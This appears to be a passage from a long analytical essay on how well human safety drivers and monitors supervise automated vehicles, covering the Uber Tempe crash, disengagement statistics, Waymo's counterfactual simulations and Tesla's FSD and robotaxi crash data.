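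Uber also made the car less dependent on its safety driver. The new software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In an emergency, it braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only reduce the impact, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a newer version of its software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed the failure it had spent months studying, but it provides little evidence about failures Uber hadn't yet discovered.

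The new camera would very probably have detected someone watching television, but it couldn't show that a safety driver who faced the road would brake in time.

### A supervisor in the middle range

The NTSB gives no failure rate for Uber's software, but the software's limitations put it far below human level. It did not properly account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, which any competent driver expects on a city street. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

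The car probably failed at the intermediate rate that Koopman and Osyk consider most dangerous. It drove well enough that Vasquez looked away for a third of the trip, but it still killed someone while she wasn't watching. A single crash can't show how supervision changes as software improves, though, and nobody has published how many other failures Vasquez or her colleagues caught.

It is also unclear how much the car's reliability contributed to her inattention. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But she took out her phone before the car left the garage, and people also use phones in cars they drive themselves. Eighteen of her colleagues broke the same rule, which suggests that the problem wasn't peculiar to her. But blaming the automation with confidence would require knowing how often the same people used their phones when driving manually.

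One person watching the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life, and after the crash Uber added supervision and improved its software, so the crash isn't evidence that supervisors are useless. It also isn't direct evidence about whether a supervisor can improve a car that drives better than a human, since such a car would be much less likely to make such a basic mistake.

Uber relied on its safety drivers without knowing how well they performed, and that problem does carry over to better cars. According to Streetsblog, the company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the job would be. A few hours of randomly chosen video would have shown how often safety drivers looked at their phones. The tablet also already prompted them to mark takeovers in potentially hazardous situations. By checking those takeovers against the recordings and looking for hazards that safety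 drivers had missed, Uber could have begun to estimate the miss probability.

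## What interventions and test miles can show about a supervisor

Uber's cars failed often enough that the company could have estimated how many failures its safety drivers missed. A developer with a much better car would need far longer to collect the same evidence.

### Twenty-nine demands without a miss

Safety engineers call an occasion on which a protective system has to act a demand. For a supervisor, every autonomy failure is a demand.

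Suppose a developer wants to claim that its supervisors miss fewer than one demand in ten. If they missed one in ten, their chance of catching *n* demands in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2 per cent for 28 demands and 4.7 per cent for 29. So 29 demands without a miss support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock use the same formula to test cars: *n* = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where *n* is the number of trials, C is the confidence and R is the probability of success on each trial. They count each mile as a trial, but for a supervisor each trial is a demand, which arises only when the car fails.

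| Autonomy failures per million miles | Average miles to collect 29 demands | Failure-free miles to show that the car fails no more often than this |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 580,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 14.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 | 145 million | 15 million |

Kalra and Paddock point out that cars get harder to assess as they improve, because failures become so rare. The same problem makes a supervisor even harder to assess. In every row, testing the supervisor takes nearly ten times as many miles as testing the car, and for a claimed miss probability of 0.01 it would take about a hundred times as many.

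Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The supervisor's test would require more than half that distance, all of it with a supervisor on board. If 400 supervisors each covered 100 miles every working day, the test would take about 14 and a half years. Almost every one of the 29 demands would probably fall to a different supervisor, so the test would measure the group's average performance and provide little information about any one supervisor.

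Even a good supervisor could easily fail this test. One who misses 2 per cent of demands has only a 56 per cent chance of getting through 29 without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to 46 demands, which would take the best car 230 million miles. The car's 15 million miles are also a minimum, since a car that fails exactly 0.2 times per million miles would pass only one time in twenty.

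Showing that the car and supervisor together crash no more often than a human driver doesn't get harder as the car improves. If human drivers crash twice per million miles, it takes about 1.5 million crash-free miles, however the car and supervisor divide the work. A developer can therefore still show that supervised testing is safe enough long after it has lost any practical way to show how much the supervisor contributes.

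### Which takeovers prevented a crash

To count demands, a developer has to know which takeovers were necessary. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their disengagements, and publishes the reports. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) collected the reports from 2014 to 2020 and kept 14,282 disengagements after removing very short and repetitive entries. Test drivers started more than 80 per cent of these. Many descriptions explain little. An Uber entry from March 2018 reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", and a Waymo entry from 2017 gives the cause as "a software discrepancy". Neither shows whether the car was about to crash.

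In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) analysed 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They used software reliability growth models, which extrapolate from past failures to predict when the next will occur. They compared each model's earlier forecasts with what then happened and corrected for the errors, rather than trusting any single model. They recommend using the resulting forecasts to plan road tests.

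In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the same five researchers explain why nobody should use such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Needless takeovers inflate the count, while dangers that neither the car nor the supervisor notices go unrecorded if, by luck, nothing happens. Both errors depend on the supervisor, who probably gets worse as the software gets better, as Koopman and Osyk also argue.

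A hypothetical fleet meets 200 dangerous situations in a year. Its supervisors take over in 180 of them and also take over needlessly 100 times, so the company reports 280 disengagements. The next year it reports 140. The car may have improved and met only 100 dangerous situations, of which the supervisors caught 90, with 50 needless takeovers. Or it may still have met 200, and the supervisors, who now trusted it more, caught only 110 and took over needlessly 30 times. Missed dangers would have fallen from 20 to 10 in the first case and risen to 90 in the second. If none of them ended in a crash, the company's report would be the same in both cases.

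A long downward trend in disengagements doesn't mean that every software update is an improvement, and a forecast made just after a bad update won't reflect the change until the car fails again. Updates also change which failures the supervisor has to catch, so a developer that collects its 29 demands over five versions of the software has only about six for each version.

The researchers add that using disengagements to measure safety encourages companies to reduce the count instead of the danger. A supervisor who hesitates to take over would lower the count and make the vehicle look safer.

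They also say that better monitoring and analysis of the logs might remove the spurious entries and find the missing ones. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, removed spurious entries from the records of an unusual kind of supervision, in which safety drivers in Las Vegas watched over 25 trainees driving the cars remotely. Hans and Adamy used video to classify each takeover and counted only those in which the safety driver had responded appropriately to the trainee's mistake. This left 183 takeovers in 14,292 kilometres, or one every 78 kilometres. Takeovers became much less frequent over each trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off.

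The trainees probably did improve, as people learning a skill usually do. But the safety drivers may also have relaxed as the trainees gained experience, and a count of appropriate takeovers can't separate the two effects. To do that, someone would have to search the video for mistakes that the safety driver let pass.

### What would have happened without the takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates what the car would have done if the supervisor had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses this method in a detailed account of Waymo's testing near Phoenix. The data cover 6.1 million miles with a trained supervisor in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

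For each disengagement, Waymo gave a simulator the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover. The simulator ran the software version that had been driving and calculated the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. Waymo then checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user. If it did, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved in response to the car, and Waymo checked again for contact.

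The second model is necessary because the takeover changed what other people did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian beside the road. Its supervisor sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again. In a simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing. If the vehicle behind follows the same path it took in reality, it hits the car, but its driver would probably have slowed too.

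In simulation, more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no contact. The raw count of disengagements is therefore about a thousand times the number of demands on the supervisor, though it includes every time automated driving ended, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

Schwall and colleagues report 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. They count even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and they expect that none of the 47 would have caused severe injury. The 29 include two real contacts, which Waymo classed as simulated because they followed a takeover and would have been worse without it, so 20 contacts actually happened. The supervisors prevented the other 27.

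Schwall and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of the miss probability, which they don't calculate themselves. One actual contact happened in a driverless car, which leaves 46 events with a supervisor on board. The supervisors prevented 27 of them and failed to prevent 19, or 41 per cent. In 13 of those 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was stopped, and a supervisor could have done little about most of these. Excluding all 13, the figure falls to 6 in 33, or 18 per cent.

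In 6.1 million miles with a supervisor on board, only seven contacts severe enough to set off an airbag happened or would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened. The supervisors prevented five of them or made them less severe. In one of the other two, a speeding car hit the Waymo from behind, and in the other, a car ran a red light. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that a supervisor fails to prevent or lessen such a contact runs from about 4 to 71 per cent.

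If the simulations are roughly right, the supervisors were useful. In four cases the Waymo was slowing for a right turn when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The supervisor took over each time. In the simulations without the takeover, the car continued its turn and collided. A person may well recognise an impatient driver sooner than the software does.

Schwall and colleagues expect trained supervisors to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because supervisors don't have to steer or plan a route and can give their full attention to being ready. So they warn against treating the supervisors' record as typical of human drivers. But they have no measurement of the supervisors' attention, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that having less to do can make people less attentive.

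The count of prevented contacts also depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one simulated collision, a car drives the wrong way in the Waymo's lane at night. The Waymo brakes to a stop, and the other car hits it at 29 miles an hour. The supervisor is credited with preventing this crash only because Waymo assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

When paths overlapped, Waymo's model gave each road user a single fixed response, although real people's reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened in reality, and that some harmless simulations might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted. Even a very small error rate would matter, because the 27 prevented contacts are less than 0.1 per cent of the disengagements, which means there were more than 27,000 disengagements.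 If the simulator wrongly produced a contact in one of every thousand harmless takeovers, it would add at least 27 false contacts and double the number that supervisors appeared to prevent.

In a companion report on its safety methods, Waymo (2020) describes checking the simulator on a closed course, for example to make sure the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. It has no equivalent check for what another road user would have done, and acknowledges a fair degree of uncertainty about human behaviour. It also uses models that produce a range of human responses, which would at least show how many of the prevented contacts depend on a particular reaction time.

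Newer methods address parts of this problem. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that keeps running the driving software in a simulated copy of the road after a human takes over. In one test, a car was turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle when the safety driver braked to let it pass. In the simulation, the software braked less and completed the turn first, while the oncoming vehicle slowed down. The researchers treat this as an inappropriate takeover. A developer could use such results to count needless takeovers, and it needs that count to calculate the supervisor's net effect. But this takeover was needless only if the oncoming driver really would have slowed down, and it was sensible for the supervisor not to rely on that.

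*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses a simulator to test world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. A real drive has only one outcome, so it can't show whether a model correctly predicts what would have happened if the car had acted differently. A simulator can run the same scene twice and change only what the test car does. This is a good way to find models that predict badly, but the other vehicles follow the same fixed scripts in both runs, so the benchmark can't test whether a model predicts how other drivers would react.

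### What prior evidence can add

Even with perfect simulation, a very good car would produce too few demands. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to manage with fewer, by combining them with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this method to the car's rate of fatal accidents.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely know enough to justify so much detail, and when there are few or no failures to learn from, the details they invent can determine the answer. The conservative method starts with one limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, and assumes whatever is least favourable about everything else. After *n* miles without a fatal accident, the confidence that the car's rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

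*confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

Here, ε is the goal and θ is the prior confidence that the car meets it. The formula puts all the remaining doubt on cars whose rate is only just worse than *p*, because those are harder to detect than a car with a rate ten times higher, which would soon be noticed.

In the researchers' example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundred times lower and θ is 0.9. Suppose the car drives 69 million miles without a fatal accident. A car that meets the goal has a 99.3 per cent chance of doing this, and a car just worse than a human has a 47 per cent chance. Weighting these by the prior beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.993 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. The first is 95 per cent of the total, so confidence in the goal rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Kalra and Paddock's formula, which uses no prior belief, requires 275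 million miles. But someone who starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles to reach 95 per cent.

The same arithmetic works for a supervisor if demands replace miles. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that its supervisors miss no more than 1 per cent of demands, and wants 95 per cent confidence that they miss no more than 10 per cent. It then needs 8 demands without a miss instead of 29. The car with 0.2 failures per million miles would take 40 million miles to produce those 8 demands. If the developer's initial confidence is 10 per cent, it needs 54 demands, or 270 million miles.

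The 90 per cent is hard to justify for a human supervisor. For a car, the researchers suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, but they can't verify a person this way. A developer could use training records and staged tests, but its confidence would then depend on whether people behave the same way after months without a failure, which is what it was trying to find out.

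The formula also assumes that the probability is the same on every trial and that the trials are independent. This is only an approximation for a car, and a worse one for a supervisor, who may be tired in the sixth hour of a shift and very alert for weeks after a narrow escape.

The researchers extend the method to software updates. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident and they are 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

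To apply its evidence about supervisors to a new version, a developer would need similar confidence that the supervisors miss no more failures than before. But supervisors probably watch better software less closely, so the developer should be less confident of this after a big improvement. If its confidence is 10 per cent or less, and θ is still 0.9, the method gives no support to the claim, however many demands the supervisors catch.

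Conservative Bayesian inference is more useful for assessing the car and supervisor together, because it was designed for quantities like their combined crash rate. A developer who uses it also has to state how much of its confidence in a supervisor comes from observed demands and how much from prior belief.

### Tests that don't wait for a real failure

The remaining option is to create demands or to measure something that should predict how supervisors respond to them.

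Gaze is the easiest to measure, because a camera can record it on every mile. It can also disprove a claim that supervisors miss fewer than one in ten sudden failures. If they spend 15 per cent of their time in glances too long to let them react to a sudden failure, and failures are as likely during those glances as at any other time, they will miss at least 15 per cent of them. But supervisors who watch the road all the time could still have almost any miss rate, because a driver can watch an obstacle and still hit it, as the Volvo drivers did.

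On a closed course, a developer can measure how quickly and correctly supervisors respond once they recognise a failure. Anyone who fails this test shouldn't supervise on public roads. But supervisors expect a failure on a test track, and no longer do after months of flawless driving, so their track results are best treated as an upper limit on how well they will do in traffic.

Simulators let researchers stage failures that would be too dangerous with real people nearby, such as a car turning into oncoming traffic. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between simulated and real takeovers, both in workload and in how useful and satisfying people found the system. They also cite a finding that people perceive less risk in a simulator, and note that most such studies had fewer than 100 participants.

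Recent simulator work still has these limits. *Ozone* (2026) put ten drivers through ten emergency takeovers, with and without a display of hazards that eye tracking suggested they had missed. This goes further than measuring gaze alone because it compares where drivers are attending with where the danger is. But only each driver's first response resembles a surprise, and ten first responses without a miss would show only that the miss probability is below 26 per cent. The study also defines the success rate as successful takeovers divided by attempts. If an attempt means a takeover that the driver began, a driver who never reacted wouldn't count as a failure.

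*Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) uses a simulator to judge whether drivers can cope with system failures, and acknowledges that drivers may misuse a system they believe to be practically flawless. However, the simulated car announces a takeover with a sound and a visual message, so the test covers only failures that the car detects.

A developer can come closest to testing the supervisor's real task by staging faults without warning during ordinary shifts. The car might drift within its lane or brake late for a distant queue of traffic, and the test measures whether the supervisor acts before an automatic backup corrects the fault.

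Planting faults frequently would change what the test measures. A supervisor who gets one planted fault a month, or about one every 2,100 miles, is in effect watching a car that fails nearly 500 times per million miles. Catching almost all of those faults is little evidence of how well a supervisor would do with a car that never seems to fail.

A better test of how supervisors respond after a long period without failures would use each person only once. A company with 400 supervisors could choose 29 who had gone several months without a failure and plant one fault for each, on different days. If all 29 responded in time, the company could claim a miss probability below 0.1 for that kind of fault, without driving 145 million miles. It would have to finish the test before supervisors started telling each other about it, and repeat it after major updates.

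Even this would measure only the faults someone thought to plant. Developers try to fix the failures they can foresee, so the 0.2 failures per million miles that remain in a very good car will mostly be ones they didn't foresee. They can't plant a representative sample of failures they don't know about.

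## Tesla's supervised driving system and its robotaxis with safety monitors

A car that fails 0.2 times per million miles needs about 145 million miles to produce 29 demands on its supervisors. By November 2025, Tesla's customers had driven more than 3.6 billion miles in North America with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, switched on, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla also runs robotaxis on a modified version of the software. Employees supervise some of these cars, and others have no supervisor on board. Tesla therefore has enough miles to measure how well people supervise its system, but it publishes figures on the crashes that happened, not on those that supervisors prevented.

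### Who supervises, and with what controls

FSD is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets and motorways. The owner, who has no special training, supervises it from the driver's seat with the ordinary controls. Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, 56 per cent more than a year earlier.

The robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, says the monitor sits in the front passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sits at the wheel because state rules require a human driver. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* conflicts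 with the account of Austin, reporting that a monitor was behind the wheel in two crashes there, in July 2025 and January 2026. The seat matters because only someone at the wheel could have used the pedals to stop the car.

The July crash shows that monitors also had to call for help when the car got into difficulty. The monitor asked for assistance, and a remote operator took over the driving. Remote operators can steer and accelerate, but they see only what the car's cameras transmit.

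In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in Cybercabs without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so nobody on board can supervise them in the usual way. Tesla also has Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, which people supervise in several cities, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026).

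### Tesla's claim that supervised driving is safer

In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 major collisions with FSD on, or one every 5.1 million miles. The average for all American drivers was one every 699,000 miles, which is the basis for Tesla's headline claim of seven times fewer major collisions. Teslas that people drove themselves, with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features, had one every 2.3 million miles, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*. Compared with those cars, Teslas with FSD on had only 2.2 times fewer major collisions per mile.

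Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that only the smaller comparison, the one within Tesla's own fleet, is relevant to whether a driver should switch FSD on. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have. Tesla largely agrees. It calls the comparison within its fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because the same equipment records both groups, and says the national average merely supports the result.

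The two sides also disagree about what counts as a crash. Tesla mostly counts collisions in which an airbag or similar device went off. Its national average comes from a federal sample of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, with or without an airbag deployment, so Koopman says the human figure includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own. Tesla replies that this sample is the closest match available. It adds that some errors may make the human figure too low, since NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Both points concern the national average and do not affect the comparison within the fleet.

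The time window affects both comparisons. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which Tesla says allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash because the system is handling a situation badly, Tesla's method counts the crash as manual driving.

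Koopman also objects that people use FSD on easier roads. Tesla has since partly answered this with *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulatory exemptions, which compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on each class of road. Using nearly 2 billion miles from 2025, it reports fewer major collisions with FSD on every class. EVwire gives the reductions as 44.7 per cent on highways, 68.8 per cent on arterial roads, 49.6 per cent on urban roads and 40.3 per cent on local streets. A different mix of highways and city streets therefore can't explain the whole advantage.

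It could still come from easier miles within each class. Suppose people drive 90 million easy miles and 10 million hard ones on urban roads, the hard ones in glare or past roadworks. FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with 0.2 crashes per million easy miles and 2 per million hard miles. If drivers use FSD for half the easy miles but only a tenth of the hard ones, the results are:

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
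|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 45 million | 1 million | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0.24 |
| Manual | 45 million | 9 million | 9 + 18 = 27 | 0.50 |

Drivers who switch FSD off before a difficult junction are supervising it well, but they also make the comparison with manual driving less fair, because more of the difficult driving is then done manually. In an invented example, this makes FSD seem to cut crashes by 52 per cent although it prevents none. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of its reported advantage arises this way. Koopman concludes that a proper comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

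### Dividing one crash rate between car and driver

Even if Tesla's figures are exactly right, they measure the safety of the car and its owner together. One major collision every 5 million miles is 0.2 per million miles. Each row of this table produces that rate if we ignore harmful interventions.

| Miles between autonomy failures | Miss probability | Increase in crashes if nobody supervised |
|---|---|---|
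| 4 million | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 500,000 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 times |

Tesla could almost do without the owner's supervision in the first row of the table, but removing it would be reckless in the last. MIT's study of Autopilot drivers found frequent tricky situations, which suggests that Tesla's older software was nearer the last row, but today's FSD could be anywhere in the table. Tesla would have to count the takeovers that prevented a major collision to find out which row applies.

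A worsening record is just as hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts the federal reports of airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. From January to September 2026 there were 414 away from highways, up 186 per cent on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 per cent. Motorhead says that crashes grew faster than miles, and that the share of FSD miles away from highways rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. That shift to harder roads might explain part of a rise in the overall crash rate, but it wouldn't explain a rise in the rate on highways.

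If the rate did rise, the software may have got worse, or it may have improved enough that owners stopped watching, as in Koopman and Osyk's valley. The increase may also partly reflect how Tesla files its reports. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes several months late, some in a single batch (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem and said it had fixed it. Year-to-year comparisons are risky until NHTSA establishes how many crashes were reported late or not at all.

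Investigators can sometimes divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the software. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that the NTSB confirmed in July 2026 that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash. This rules out the possibility that the software drove into the crash while the driver did nothing. But an override can cause a crash or come too late to prevent one, and investigators can tell which happened only by reconstructing what the car would have done without it. Outsiders often can't attempt that reconstruction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that federal records list three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, and that redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

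### Investigations of missing warnings and inattentive drivers

FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it does. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect these common conditions, or gave no alert, until immediately before impact. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that usually precedes a recall.

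NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, lists nine crashes and says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024, Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked what evidence supported the change. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

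An attentive driver will notice fog without an alert but can't tell whether the cameras are working well enough in it. After many drives through mist without trouble, the driver has a reason to think they are. Glare is worse because it can blind the driver and the cameras at the same time.

The letter also asks how Tesla keeps drivers ready to act. It quotes Tesla's public statements, including Elon Musk's reply of "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to someone who asked whether they could text while using FSD. It also cites a video Musk shared in which a driver makes espresso and sits with crossed legs, away from the pedals. An owner who believes the video is unlikely to have a foot near the brake when the car fails. NHTSA wants Tesla to list the activities it considers acceptable and to hand over any research on how quickly drivers react. It also requests monthly mileage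 for each driving mode since July 2024, which would help to check whether crashes have increased faster than miles driven. The letter makes no findings on these questions, and Tesla's website does state that drivers must supervise actively.

NHTSA opened an earlier case in October 2025 to examine 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A red light is normally easy to see, so a more attentive driver might have prevented several of these crashes. However, one can't infer from 14 crashes in 58 reports how often drivers miss a failure, because an owner who brakes in time at a red light will rarely report it to the regulator.

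### Crashes with a monitor on board

Companies that operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA. Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes between July and November 2025. Jacobs divides about 500,000 miles by nine and gets one crash every 55,000 miles. But Fortune (2026) puts the fleet's paid mileage through November at about 700,000, which would mean one crash every 78,000 miles. By mid-January 2026 there had been 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

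Several news reports compare these rates with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because its reports include contacts that nobody would call the police about. Loynds lists a pothole hit at 5 miles an hour and a collision with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour among the later reports. Jacobs suggests that human drivers have one crash per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. Humans still do better by that estimate, but it may not include such small bumps either.

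CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that crashes in July and October 2025 caused minor injuries. Tesla did not disclose that the July crash had led to a hospital visit until it amended its report five months later, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

Tesla at first redacted every crash description, then released 17 of them in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concludes that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault, though some were worrying. This weakens any argument that treats the number of crashes as a measure of bad software, and it means that a monitor could have done little about many of them.

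In two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving. After the monitor asked for help in July 2025, the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Each car crashed despite having two people responsible for it. The monitors may have trusted the remote operator as others trust the software, or they may have had no time to react. The combined crash rate therefore depends on the software's failures, the monitor's misses and the remote operator's driving, and a count of crashes can't separate the three.

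The monitors may also have prevented many crashes. Weeks after the launch, people filmed robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla about the videos. If monitors kept such errors from causing crashes, the crash count understates both how badly the cars drove and how effective the monitors were.

### Removing the monitors

Tesla began offering rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one car at a time was operating without a monitor, in a small part of the Austin service area.

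The public had little evidence to judge the decision by. The robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, all with monitors, and had been in 14 crashes, whose descriptions Tesla was still redacting. Even with no crashes, that would have been too few miles to show that a car crashes no more often than a human, which takes roughly 1.5 million failure-free miles. Tesla may have had much better evidence internally, for example from simulations of what would have happened if the monitors had not intervened. Musk told investors that the company wanted to expand as fast as it could without harming anyone, and that a single injury would be worldwide news, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. The risk of such publicity gives Tesla a strong motive to be careful, but investors could not learn from his remarks how often the monitors had been needed.

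Remote operators took over one of the monitor's functions, dealing with stuck cars. Motorhead counts five crashes under remote driving since the service began, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the operator took control to recover a car that had already stopped or couldn't continue, not to respond to a failure at speed. Loynds points out that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but takeovers that went well wouldn't appear in those reports.

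The record since January allows a rough comparison between cars with and without monitors. Motorhead, a blogger who tallies the federal reports, counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. All 24 happened in May or later. Loynds also gives a total of more than 40. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports Tesla's own mileage in July as 2.5 million paid miles, including 380,000 without a monitor. Motorhead puts the driverless fleet at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

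| Period | On board | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Monitor | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Mid-January to September 2026 | Monitor | 5 | At least 1.3 million | At least 260,000 |
| Late January to September 2026 | No monitor | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 |

At face value, Tesla's robotaxis without a safety monitor have crashed at least three times as often as those with one over the same months. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. If the mileages are right, this is the best evidence in Tesla's record that its monitors prevented crashes.

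The mileages are doubtful, though. The 1.3 million is Tesla's July total minus the January estimate and the driverless miles, and that total may include Bay Area rides with a driver at the wheel. Tesla might report crashes on those rides as driver-assistance crashes, in which case they wouldn't be among the five. If only about 400,000 of the 1.3 million miles came from cars with monitors in other cities, the two rates would be equal. The first two rows also cast doubt on the mileages, because the crash rate of monitored cars seems to have fallen by more than three-quarters almost immediately. Better software could have contributed, but a change in what the mileage includes could also lower the rate.

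The driverless miles may also be harder to drive. Loynds says Tesla dropped an 11 p.m. curfew on its driverless Cybercabs in Austin and now offers robotaxi rides around the clock. Some of the 24 crashes would have happened even with a safety monitor on board, such as one in which another vehicle hit a driverless Cybercab from behind.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to video, and the agency hasn't yet decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, a bored monitor might well notice the speeding, since it lasts for several seconds and most drivers recognize a school zone.

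Tesla could measure its monitors' effect by assigning them at random to cars with the same software in the same city. If cars without monitors crash once every 83,000 miles and monitors prevent half of those crashes, about 4 million miles in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The driverless fleet had already covered about half that distance by September. But most crashes in such a trial would be low-speed scrapes, so the results might show little about how well monitors prevent severe crashes, which are rare.

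## Waymo's removal of the supervisor from the vehicle

Waymo's cars have driven far more miles than Tesla's without a supervisor on board, and Waymo publishes the mileage. When no one in the car can prevent a crash, the miss probability is 1, and the crash rate doesn't have to be divided between the car and a supervisor. Waymo's record therefore shows how safely its cars drive without a supervisor, at least on the kinds of road where they have driven.

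### From safety drivers to empty seats

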